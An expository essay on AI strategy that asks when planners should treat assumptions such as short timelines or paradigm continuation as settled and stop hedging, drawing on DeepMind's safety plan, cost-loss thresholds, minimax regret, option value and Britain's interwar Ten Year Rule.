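# Treating questions of AI strategy as settled, and when to stop hedging

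## What it means to treat a strategic question as settled

AI strategy is the study of which actions would make the arrival of advanced AI go better. In *Framing AI strategy*, Stein-Perlman (2023) describes it as research that informs interventions, based on the view that AI is important. AI companies, governments, charities and independent researchers take part. Much of their planning concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though writers differ on the exact threshold.

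Planners have to act before they know some of the facts that determine the right action. People in the field have argued for years over whether AGI will grow out of the methods companies use today, whether it will come in small steps or in one leap, and whether governments will step in. Some planners now take particular answers to such questions as given, build on them, and spend little or nothing on preparing for the possibility that they are wrong. This saves money and time, but it is a bet, and whether it is a good one depends on more than how likely the answer is to be right.

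### Terms

Suppose a school is planning its sports day, which should be held on the field if the day is dry and in a hired hall if it is wet. Whether it will rain is therefore a *crux*, a question whose answer would change which strategy is best. The school would choose the same plan with or without a breeze, so whether the day will be breezy is not a crux.

The head teacher's *credence* in a dry day is the probability she gives it, say 0.9. She paints lanes on the grass, draws up a timetable for the field and tells parents to bring sun hats. She is now *conditioning* on dry weather, which means she plans as if it were certain, whatever her credence. She also pays £200 to keep the hall reserved. The reservation is a *hedge*, meaning work or spending that is useful mainly if the planning assumption is false. If she cancels it, she is treating the weather as *settled*, though rain is as likely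 as before. In general, a planner treats a strategic question as settled when she stops hedging against the other answer.

A person can believe a claim, plan as if it were true, or give up the alternative without doing the other two. A head teacher who thinks there is only a 40% chance of dry weather may still prepare the field timetable first, because it takes three weeks and the indoor one takes an afternoon. One who thinks the chance is 99% may still keep the hall reserved if the owner charges nothing. And one who forgets to renew the reservation has settled the question without forming any view of the weather.

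The distinction matters because the acts need different arguments. A good forecast supports the head teacher's belief that it will stay dry. To justify cancelling the hall, she also needs to know the fee and how bad it would be if it rained and three hundred children had no shelter.

### Conditioning without belief

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made conditioning a deliberate method in *AI strategy nearcasting* (Karnofsky, 2022). He writes that choosing what to fund is difficult because many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. He therefore asks what people should do if transformative AI, which could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrived in a world otherwise much like the present one. He adapted the name "nearcasting" from nowcasting, in which a forecaster estimates who would win an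 election held today.

Karnofsky described a specific scenario in which the leaders of a fictional company, Magma, have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. It can also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without expecting a competitor to release a similar, less safe one in the meantime.

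He did not believe all of this. If the world has changed so little when transformative AI is so close, the transition must be very abrupt, and he expected the real one to be somewhat slower. He still thought the scenario was useful, partly because people reason better about a concrete case. He also argued that if transformative AI comes soon, the scenario's assumptions are most likely to hold and people will have the least time to react, so thinking in advance is most valuable in that case. Planners might also learn something by repeating the exercise as the world changed, though he would not go so far as to call this a "good" feedback loop.

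Karnofsky intended to relax the assumption afterwards and see which conclusions changed. Used as he described, nearcasting gives a funder no reason to abandon work aimed at other futures. The risk is that readers will remember Magma but forget that Karnofsky chose this invented example partly for convenience.

Many open questions look resolved to a planner who actually expects AGI within about four years. In the 2010s, the question of how governments and companies should divide responsibility for AGI was abstract because nobody knew which governments or companies would be involved. A planner with a four-year horizon can name the heads of state and the leading laboratories, so the question becomes one about particular people. This planner believes the conditions hold rather than assuming them for an exercise, so the conclusion is only as secure as the belief in a short timeline.

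Even on that horizon, much is uncertain. China may invade Taiwan and disrupt America's main source of new AI chips, the US government may turn against its own leading AI company, and the US and Europe may stop being allies. A treaty to pause AI development could be an excellent option in some of these futures, but it is hopeless if the US and China are at war. So a planner can treat the question of who the main actors are as settled and still want a portfolio of strategies. Some of these, such as transparency rules for AI companies, are useful in most futures. Methods for verifying a pause treaty are vital in some futures and irrelevant in others, so they are a hedge for anyone whose plans assume no pause.

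### The assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plan

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They plan for AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They name five core assumptions and draw a consequence from each.

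| Assumption | What it means | What the authors do because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continuation | Developers will go on building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, by broadly the present methods | Work on oversight and training techniques suited to systems that learn |
| No human ceiling | AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people | Use AI to help supervise AI |
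| Uncertain timelines | Nobody can date highly capable AI with confidence, and arrival by 2030 is plausible | Favour "anytime" measures, which developers could adopt at short notice |
| Potential for accelerating improvement | AI that does research could speed up the making of better AI | Prepare to speed up safety research with AI as well |
| Approximate continuity | General capabilities will not jump far ahead of inputs such as computing power and research effort, though they may rise very fast by the calendar | Test and correct the approach step by step, and defer preparation for far stronger systems |

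The entries treat questions as settled in different ways. On timelines, Shah and colleagues plan for a short timeline without being convinced of it. They say they are highly uncertain, but they plan this way because measures that aren't ready would be useless if AGI arrived soon. They also hedge, at least in their advice to others, by recommending investment in slower research that could make AI safer still, including agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) and formal mathematical methods. Such research pays off mainly if AGI takes longer to arrive.

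They come closer to settling the question of continuity. They say their approach need not withstand arbitrarily capable systems, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later research. This is sensible if capabilities rise in steps small enough for researchers to see the next danger coming. If the steps are large, researchers will not have prepared for those risks by the time they arise.

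Shah and colleagues also describe two developments that would falsify their assumption that the current paradigm will continue. They define that paradigm by its reliance on more computation and data, on learning and search, and on more efficient algorithms. The first possibility is that progress might slow to an indefinite crawl before AI became capable of severe harm. Much of their research would then lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also disappear, and they describe the plan as failing "relatively gracefully". The second is that a new paradigm might replace the current one, in which case many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach.

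These ways of being wrong have such different consequences that a single overall credence in the paradigm would be a poor guide to how much to spend on hedges. A laboratory could reasonably ignore the prospect of a wall and still prepare for a new paradigm, even if it thought the wall more likely.

The paper's conditions for continuity are looser. They allow sudden gains in capability that are not too large, too frequent or too general. The paper puts no numbers on "too frequent" or "too general", so two people could disagree about whether a given event had broken the assumption.

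They also limit their case for the paradigm to about five years, to 2030, and expect to revise some of their assumptions. Samuel Albanie, who contributed mainly to this part of the paper, told Filan (2025), in episode *45* of the podcast AXRP, that a new plan within that period was highly likely. He had found it useful to make implicit assumptions explicit and ask when the team would need to abandon them. He also described the team's research as a somewhat diversified portfolio that would "collapse or concentrate" as events unfolded, meaning that the team plans to drop hedges as evidence comes in.

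### Why planners stop hedging

Hedges take people and money that the main plan could use, and they can also turn out to be worthless. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers who prepare for distant problems may end up with safeguards that are infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. They therefore defer work on the more speculative risks until better evidence arrives.

A second reason to treat a question as settled is that researchers need something definite to work on. Shah and colleagues call it infeasible to design effective safeguards without a basic model of how developers will build AI. In the interview with Albanie, Filan said that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research directions. Albanie replied that the paradigm assumption was among the looser ones. It would still hold if developers replaced the transformer, the neural-network design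 behind today's language models, but not if they switched to uploading human brains.

Concrete work has become more attractive. Introducing a later podcast interview with Karnofsky, Wiblin recalls that AI safety used to mean theorising or trying to persuade people to care, with little feedback. By then, Karnofsky thought people with almost any skill could find useful work. Much of that work is possible because researchers have real systems to study, and studying them is more useful if AGI resembles them.

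Some planners drop a line of work because they expect others to take it up later with far greater resources. A reader of *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on which problems people must tackle now, accepted this reasoning only where the later effort is certain. In the reader's example, there is a 50% chance that others will eventually do more than a hundred times as much work on a topic. If nobody does that work in the other half of cases, effort spent today keeps about half its value, a much smaller discount than one would expect from the hundredfold figure.

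People can come to treat a question as settled without ever deciding it, because they lack the time to examine it. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk, something's…* describes newcomers to AI safety who absorb the prevailing views, pick a project and carry it out. Their fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, barely long enough to get a project going, so they skip examining its foundations. This is one person's impression, and the author admits to projecting from experience, but the mechanism is plausible. *My research agenda and work* describes something similar in the research itself: most alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, either studies current systems or theorises about idealised agents. Someone who starts studying current systems adopts the assumption that future AI will be like them, perhaps without noticing.

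### What they risk

The most obvious risk is that the assumption is false and nobody has prepared for that. Broad agreement among experts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Many of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) expected the first human-level AI to come from the same paradigm as the language models of the day, scaled up and adapted. A smaller handful thought it would take larger breakthroughs. A planner who agrees with the majority may still have to decide how much to prepare for the minority being right.

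Treating a question as settled can also hide options. *What's the short timeline plan*, a post by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, assumes that governments would not react in time. One commenter found this assumption reasonable, but a plan built on it leaves out work that could make the US government more likely to get involved, or more likely to act well if it did. What governments do about AI depends partly on what people prepare for them and ask of them.

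People can also forget an assumption once they treat it as settled. Shah and colleagues give five assumptions in the body of their paper but only four in the summary at the front, where the continuation of the current paradigm appears only as a qualifying phrase in the claim about human ceilings. They were probably just saving space, but many people read only the summary of a long document, and someone who does not know that a plan rests on an assumption will not notice when events undermine it.

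### The assumptions in question

Planning for advanced AI now relies heavily on five assumptions. The first is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, will lead to AGI. A hedge against this being wrong is research that would still be useful if AGI came from another method. The second is that progress will be gradual, which makes safeguards against a sudden leap look wasteful. Third, many planners assume that AGI will come soon, under today's leaders and companies, so they see little point in building institutions that need fifteen years to mature. The fourth and fifth are that commercial competition will continue and that no coordinated global pause will interrupt it. Planners who accept both have little reason to fund treaty drafts or verification methods.

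Google DeepMind's researchers adopt versions of the assumptions about deep learning and gradual progress. They leave open when AGI will arrive, and they exclude governance from their paper's scope, though they describe governance as at least as important as the technical work.

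## How confident one must be before dropping a hedge

Hedging against these five assumptions being wrong costs money, and at some level of confidence the money does more good elsewhere. That level differs from hedge to hedge. The head teacher who is 90% sure of a dry sports day can calculate hers. Suppose rain would cost the school £5,000 in refunds and wasted food if it had no hall, and the hall would save half of this, since the children could not sprint indoors. With a 10% chance of rain, the £200 reservation saves £250 on average, so she should keep it. If a better forecast made her 93% sure, the average saving would fall to £175 and she should cancel.

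### A single hedge

Let q be a planner's credence in an assumption and c the cost of a hedge. Let L be the loss she would suffer without the hedge if the assumption turned out to be false, and r the share of that loss that the hedge would avert. She needs the hedge only if the assumption is false, which has probability 1 − q, and it then saves her rL. On average it saves (1 − q)rL. She should pay for it while this is more than c, and drop it when

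q > 1 − c/(rL)

The right-hand side is the *threshold credence*, above which this hedge is no longer worth its cost. Suppose a hedge costs 1 unit and, when she needs it, prevents 20 units of a 100-unit loss. She should keep it until her credence in the assumption passes 95%, when the chance of needing the hedge falls below one in twenty. At 90%, which most people would call confident, the hedge still saves twice its cost on average.

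Meteorologists have used this reasoning for about a century. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces the "cost-loss" model to work by Ångström in 1922. In this model, someone who would suffer from bad weather, such as ice on a road, can pay for protection or risk the loss. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. At that ratio, a road authority that salts the roads on nights with an 11% chance of ice will do so unnecessarily on most of them but still save money overall.

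Doctors face the same choice when they must either treat a patient or not, though the evidence only makes a disease more or less likely. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold of probability as the link between the evidence and the decision to act. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses malaria as an example of a disease that doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and they must act fast. They want to be almost certain before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

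*The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, in which a doctor compares the expected value of treating with that of not treating. The two are equal when the probability of disease is H/(H + B), where H is the net harm of treating a patient without the disease and B is the net benefit of treating a patient with it. For a hedge, H is the cost c and B is rL − c, so the formula becomes c/(rL), as before.

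Unlike people who plan for AI, forecasters and doctors make the same kind of decision many times. Palmer and Richardson's user can check after a season whether the forecasts were valuable. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can test a planner's 95% credence against a run of trials. The formula also assumes that a dropped hedge cannot be restored, but a planner who could rebuild it in time could drop it at a lower credence. Finally, the formula treats q as fixed, although planners' actions can change how likely an assumption is to hold.

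Even so, the formula rules out the common mistake of treating a credible outcome as certain. In *Broad Timelines* (from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also think it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, so the mayor carries on as if it will, without checking what any precaution would cost. At those odds, any precaution that costs less than a fifth of what it would save in an eruption is worth buying.

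If the loss L is 1 million instead of 100, the threshold for dropping the same hedge rises to 99.9995%. A planner who thinks human extinction is at stake could therefore justify almost any precaution, including many that she could not afford together. But if extinction is also possible when her assumption is true, spending money on the hedge leaves less for work that might prevent extinction in that case. She then has to weigh the hedge's benefit directly against the harm to her main plan.

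### A fixed budget

Suppose she has a budget B to divide between two scenarios, one in which the assumption is true and one in which it is false. Spending x on a scenario is worth ln(1 + x/k) if that scenario happens and nothing if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm and k sets how quickly returns diminish. If k is 10, a little more money does half as much good once a scenario has received 10 units as it did at the start.

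Let B be 100, and let p be the probability of the alternative, the scenario in which the assumption is false. If she puts everything into the main plan, the last pound there adds value at a rate of (1 − p)/110. The first pound moved to the hedge would add value at a rate of p/10. She should start hedging when the second rate is higher, which happens when p is above 10/120, or 8.3%. In general the hedge vanishes when

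p < k/(B + 2k)

So she should drop the hedge entirely once she is about 92% confident in the assumption. If the probability p of the alternative is above 8.3%, she should spend 120p − 10 units on the hedge. That is 2 units at 10%, 14 units at 20%, and half the budget at 50%.

Two changes to the example change the threshold substantially. If success in the alternative is worth three times as much as success in the main scenario, the first pound of hedging is also worth three times as much, and the planner should keep hedging until the alternative's probability falls below 2.9%. If the stakes are equal but other people have already spent 10 units on the alternative, they have taken the best opportunities. The planner's first pound then does only half as much good there, so she should stop hedging once the alternative's probability falls below 15.4%.

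| Case | The hedge vanishes when the alternative's probability is below | Threshold credence in the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes, nobody else working on the alternative | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Stakes three times higher in the alternative | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| Equal stakes, others have spent 10 units on the alternative | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Equal stakes, returns that do not diminish | 50% | 50% |

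The last row is the case of linear returns, in which the hundredth unit does as much good as the first. The whole budget should then go to the scenario with the higher product of probability and stakes, which is the more likely one if the stakes are equal.

People who plan only for the likeliest scenario are therefore acting as if returns did not diminish. Ord objects to this habit using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the next term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared. With four scenarios, equal stakes and the same budget and returns as before, the best plan is to spend about 29 units on the current term, 39 on the next, 8 on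 the one after and 24 on later dates.

The threshold also depends on the size of the budget. With k still at 10, a planner with 10 units should drop the hedge when the alternative's probability falls to 33%, but a planner with 1,000 units should keep it until that probability falls below about 1%, because spending more on the main plan would add so little.

### Leverage

*Leverage* is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if a given scenario happens. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill keep leverage separate from the scenario's probability, because a planner has to multiply the two. If effort does twelve times as much good in a scenario with a 10% chance as in one with a 90% chance, the next pound is better spent on the unlikely scenario, since 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

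High stakes are one source of leverage. If success in the alternative scenario is worth three times as much as success in the main one, the alternative should get half of the 100 units at a probability of only 25%. At 30%, it should get 57.5 units, more than the main scenario, even though it is less than half as likely.

Neglect is another reason to work on an unlikely scenario. If the rest of a field has put 100 units of effort into the main scenario and none into an alternative with a 10% chance, a newcomer with one unit should put all of it into the alternative, where it does more good even if the stakes are equal. She would be working full-time on something she expects not to happen. But if a few dozen people reasoned this way without talking to each other, they would put too much into the alternative.

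Taylor and MacAskill apply the idea to the date at which AI research becomes fully automated, comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045. The usual argument favours the early date because fewer people will have had time to help and there is more risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, to remove. But later dates leave more time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem.

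They also think people have neglected how good the future would be without a takeover. The value of work to prevent a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of that future, so a person who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario might need to cut it by more than one and a half points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

Forethought gives different advice to different groups. Researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start now probably have the most leverage over takeover in the short scenario. Forethought advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, it tentatively suggests 2045, since humanity is more likely to have survived to benefit. These groups could agree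 on how likely each date is and still be right to drop different hedges.

A high-leverage project can also be worth doing despite a sizeable chance that it will come too late. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the risks humanity faces, because a book needs about five years to have much effect. But he gives only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, in which case it remains the best even after a 20% discount.

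### When the inputs are guesses

This arithmetic depends on numbers nobody has measured. For the single hedge, suppose the planner is sure of the cost and the loss but can say only that the hedge would avert between 2% and 50% of the loss. Her threshold credence could then be anywhere from 50% to 98%. Many hedges in AI strategy have effects that are just as hard to estimate. For example, it would be difficult to say even roughly how much of the harm from a sudden leap in AI capabilities a given research programme would avert.

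Taylor and MacAskill show how they estimated the value of a future without takeover. Each multiplied four probabilities for 2027 and for 2035: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe such as war or an engineered pandemic ruins civilisation, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people then reason and bargain well. Taylor's figures for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. Her total for 2035 was 0.27, or 1.29 times as much. MacAskill's totals were far lower, at 0.044 and 0.068, mainly because he put the chance of good enough values at 16% for 2027, compared with Taylor's 57%. But his total for 2035 was 1.54 times his total for 2027, a ratio not very far from Taylor's.

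Only the ratio matters when comparing two scenarios, so two people can disagree by a factor of almost five about how good the future will be and still agree about where to work, which is mildly encouraging. But the agreement may not mean much. The authors had expected the longest timelines to look best, and changed their minds partly because they had underrated how much more likely China is to dominate if AI takes longer. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short scenario first.

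Credences differ as widely. Speaking to Wiblin in August 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI but could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He therefore puts about 50% on dates after 2038, while Kokotajlo, forecasting a slightly different milestone, puts 24% on dates after January 2037. In the model with equal stakes, someone with Ord's view would spend 50 of the 100 units on late arrival, and someone with Kokotajlo's would spend about 19. Both would keep the hedge and disagree only about its size.

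### Worldview diversification

Some funders prefer not to base a decision on a single set of numbers. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides its money among several "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to do good. Karnofsky (2016) explained the practice in *Worldview Diversification*, and Coefficient Giving restates it under the same title. One worldview, for example, favours measurable help for the world's poorest people, another favours preventing global catastrophes, and a third gives weight to the suffering of animals.

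There is a good case against dividing the money. Investors spread their money because they don't know which stock will do best and are afraid of ruin. A charity that backs the wrong cause does not go bankrupt in the same sense, so it can take the gamble with the highest expected value.

One of Coefficient Giving's two main replies is moral, that some worldviews cannot be compared on a common scale. Karnofsky estimated that each dollar spent on campaigns against cages spares over 200 hens from confinement. If each hen's life is then a quarter better for two years, the campaigns add the equivalent of a full year of hen life for about a cent, while the best global health charity saved a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns are therefore 10,000 times better if a hen's year matters as much as a person's and worthless if hens do not matter at all, and a funder cannot settle which is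 true by learning more about hens' cages.

The practical reason to hedge is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews and thinks one is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the money achieves 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, it achieves 5 in the best one. Putting all the money into the best one would then achieve about 10, while spreading it evenly would achieve 5 + 9, or 14.

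AI planners' assumptions are mostly factual. Whether deep learning will lead to AGI is a factual question, so the moral reply gives little reason to hedge against the possibility that it won't. The argument from diminishing returns still applies in full, and it is also the reason to keep hedging in the budget model. It explains why the advice depends on wealth. Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving still thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area. Coefficient Giving has no precise formula for the split.

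### Minimax regret

A planner who distrusts probabilities altogether can use *minimax regret*, which means picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Her regret is the difference between the result she gets and the best result she could have got in the same circumstances. The table applies this rule to the hedge that costs 1 unit and averts a fifth of a loss of 100.

| | Assumption true | Assumption false | Largest regret |
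|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hedge | −1 | −81 | 1 |
| Drop the hedge | 0 | −100 | 19 |

A planner who wants to minimise her largest possible regret keeps the hedge, however confident she is in the assumption. Keeping it wastes at most 1 unit, while dropping it leaves her 19 units worse off than she needed to be if the assumption is false. A planner who maximises expected value and is 98% sure of the assumption drops the hedge, because her expected result is −2 without it and −2.6 with it.

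With two options and two possible states of the world, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as expected value with a credence of 50%. Here both planners would keep any hedge that costs less than half of what it would save. Minimax regret is appealing when nobody trusts the 98%, but someone who uses it because she has no idea how likely the assumption is acts as if she gave it even odds, which is hard to defend when a lot of evidence supports the assumption.

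Her choice can also depend on options that she rejects. Suppose someone proposes moving the hedge's staff to a reckless project that would gain 30 units if the assumption is true and lose 3,000 if it is false. Both planners reject the project. But its possible gain of 30 still counts towards regret if the assumption is true, so the largest regret is 31 for keeping the hedge and 30 for dropping it. The planner who uses minimax regret would therefore drop a hedge that she would have kept if nobody had mentioned the project. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare this kind of reversal to a spoiler candidate who changes the result of an election without winning it.

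### Robust decision making

Around 2000, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a more elaborate method for cases of "deep uncertainty", in which analysts can list plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. Analysts using the method test strategies against many possible futures by computer, looking for one that does reasonably well in most of them, even if it is the best in few.

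Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert applied the method to climate policy in 2000, comparing a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together. Robalino and Lempert modelled an economy of varied consumers and firms, found plausible ranges for the uncertain quantities, and chose 1,611 combinations of values to represent the full range of possibilities. They scored each policy by its regret in each future. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if consumers differed in their preferences and either the technology became cheaper at scale or people learned about it by using it. In the method's last step, analysts search the remaining possibilities for cases in which the recommended policy fails.

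People who plan for AI have no model as detailed as a climate model, so they would have to imagine most of the futures they list. A strategy can look robust just because nobody thought of a future in which it fails.

The philosopher John Broome would not use such a method even for the climate. In the passage that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, he admits that the evidence does not fix the probabilities but advises policymakers to make their best guesses and maximise expected value. But a policy can look best on the best guess and disastrous on other guesses that fit the evidence equally well. A planner whose best guess is 96% would drop the hedge whose threshold is 95%. If the evidence is just as compatible with 85%, she may be giving up a hedge that saves three times its cost on average.

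The choice that is right for most of the credences the evidence allows can depend on whether they are expressed as probabilities or as odds, so counting credences doesn't settle whether to keep the hedge. Suppose the credences run from 80% to 99%. The planner should keep the hedge at every credence below 95%, which is about four-fifths of the range. Expressed as odds, the same range runs from 4 to 1 up to 99 to 1 and the threshold is 19 to 1, so she should keep the hedge over less than a sixth of the range.

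So to say that most of the plausible credences favour an option, she needs a view about how much each one counts. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a view implicitly assigns probabilities to the credences. If the weights are probabilities, she can average the credences into a single one, which is 89.5% if she weights the percentages equally and about 97% if she weights the odds equally.

They do offer a way out, though they are unsure how many people it will persuade. Perhaps no single credence is correct and the right response to thin evidence is a vague opinion, in which case weights on the different credences are not probabilities of anything. This does not help an analyst who counts futures instead of credences, since exactly one of the futures will happen.

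Mogensen and Thorstad are more confident about how to define a good enough result. RAND's researchers usually measure it by regret, which compares each option with the best one available, so adding a "spoiler" option can change how the others rank. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard that does not depend on the available options, especially where catastrophe is possible. They point out that people would call it a catastrophe if the Earth became uninhabitable, even if nothing could have prevented it.

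A fixed standard can also lead a planner to ignore a hedge's partial benefits. If she accepts any result better than −90, keeping the hedge is acceptable whether or not the assumption holds, while dropping it is acceptable only if the assumption holds. If she sets the bar at −50, both choices fail when the assumption is false, even though the hedge would avert a fifth of the loss. Most hedges against AI risk would avert only part of the harm, so a planner who used a strict standard could end up abandoning them all.

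Calculating expected values and looking for robust choices can be parts of the same process. Lempert's *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* suggests using cost-benefit analysis to find which disagreements change the ranking of the options. A planner can do this with the threshold formula. If her plausible credences run from 60% to 85% and the threshold is 95%, she should keep the hedge and need not argue about the exact figure.

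When the range includes the threshold, she can at least compare the possible mistakes. If the right credence is 99%, keeping the hedge wastes 0.8 units on average. If it is 80%, dropping the hedge loses 3 units on average. That difference is a reason to keep the hedge while she looks for better evidence or a version that takes fewer resources. This comparison again uses minimax regret, now over a range of credences that she has some reason to believe, and she would still have to defend the 80% figure.

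## Whether a dropped hedge can be restored in time

A dropped hedge can often be restored, but the threshold formula doesn't account for this. A head teacher who cancels the hall can try to book it again on the morning of the sports day, and she may succeed if nobody else has taken it. How confident of dry weather she must be before cancelling depends partly on her chances of getting the hall back once she sees clouds.

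### The value of keeping a choice open

At 93% confidence in a dry day, she should cancel the £200 reservation. Suppose the owner then offers to hold the hall for £20 until Wednesday, when the forecast will be reliable. She would pay the £200 only if rain was forecast. There is a 7% chance of that, and the hall would then save her £2,500, or £2,300 after the £200 fee, so the offer is worth 0.07 × £2,300 − £20, or £141. She would miss the value of waiting if she compared only the average results of booking and cancelling.

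Economists call this benefit *option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out a version of it for wild land. Nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it, but an owner who leaves it alone this year can still build next year. If she will learn in the meantime how much people value the wilderness, waiting has extra value, even if she doesn't mind risk. The OECD defines option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more, so the head teacher's £20 would buy nothing without Wednesday's forecast.

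In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry studied a similar problem, in which planners had to decide whether to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends the result to more cases than economists had recognised, but the result fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

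Option value can also be a reason not to pay for a hedge. Money spent on equipment with a single use, such as a fishing fleet, is hard to recover, so spending it is irreversible too. A planner keeps more options open by holding on to her money if she could build the hedge quickly enough after a warning, and by maintaining the hedge if she couldn't. She therefore has to compare how long the hedge would take to build with how much time a warning would give her.

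### Warning time and restart time

*Warning time* is the time between the first clear sign that an assumption is false and the moment the planner needs the hedge. *Restart time* is the time she would need to rebuild the hedge after dropping it.

Suppose a hedge costs 1 unit a year for four years. There is a 10% chance that the planner's assumption is wrong, in which case a ready hedge would save 60 units. If she drops the hedge and gets no warning, she loses all 60 units in that case. Keeping it therefore saves 6 units on average and costs 4, so she should keep it.

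Now suppose the warning time is half the restart time. If she dropped the hedge, she would have half of it rebuilt by the time she needed it, and that half would save 30 units. Keeping the whole hedge would save another 30 if she needed it, or 3 on average. That is less than the 4 units it takes to keep it, so she should drop it.

If w is the warning time as a share of the restart time, capped at 1, keeping the hedge adds 6(1 − w) units. This gain equals the 4 units given up to keep it when w is one third. The threshold credence becomes 1 − 4/(60(1 − w)).

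| Warning time as a share of restart time | Extra units saved by a hedge she kept | Average gain from keeping it, at a 10% chance | Threshold credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6 | 93.3% |
| One third | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| One half | 30 | 3 | 86.7% |
| Three quarters | 15 | 1.5 | 73.3% |
| All of it | 0 | 0 | Drop at any credence |

The example ignores interest and assumes that the planner pays all four years' costs before she learns whether she needs the hedge. It also assumes that rebuilding is free. If rebuilding cost 10 units, keeping the hedge would add 4 units when the warning time is half the restart time, and she would break even at that warning time instead.

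A half-built hedge may also be worth much less than half as much as a finished one. If it is useless until complete, a warning shorter than the time needed to restart the hedge is no better than no warning, and she should keep the hedge.

The length of the warning is also uncertain, and averaging it can mislead her. Suppose she has a three-in-four chance of no warning and a one-in-four chance of a warning four times as long as the restart time. The average warning is exactly long enough, so she might conclude that dropping the hedge is safe, which is the kind of mistake Henry warned about. But three times out of four she would have no time to rebuild, so keeping the hedge adds 4.5 units, more than it costs.

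Finally, the example assumes that the planner starts rebuilding as soon as she sees the sign. Governments have been much slower than that.

### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told its armed forces to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the Empire would not fight a great war for ten years. The assumption was reasonable. Germany had just lost the war, revolution had weakened Russia, and the British public wanted its government to concentrate on domestic matters, as Gibbs explains in *Grand Strategy*, a volume of the official history of the Second World War. Gibbs adds that Germany was still potentially the most powerful nation in Europe.

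In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded the government to make the rule self-renewing. The forces were to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". A ten-year period that began in 1919 would have ended in 1929, and the forces would have had to prepare as that date approached. Under the new wording the ten years restarted every day, so the forces never had an approaching date to prepare for.

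Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected to this version of the rule. He argued that nobody could, at any given moment, rule out war in the next ten years, and that it would be dangerous for Britain to be nine and a half years away from readiness. His second point, about restart time, would have been a good one even if war was unlikely. Postan (1952), in *Introductory*, the opening chapter of the official history of British war production, notes that a defence committee was to review the assumption every year and that any department could challenge it. But the rule stayed in force by default. Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, wanted to abolish it in 1931, but his foreign secretary successfully resisted. The cabinet cancelled it in March 1932, after Japan invaded Manchuria.

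The rule did well as a forecast. Britain went to war in September 1939, so a prediction of ten years without a major war was correct every day until September 1929. The cabinet abandoned the rule only two and a half years later, which left seven and a half years to prepare.

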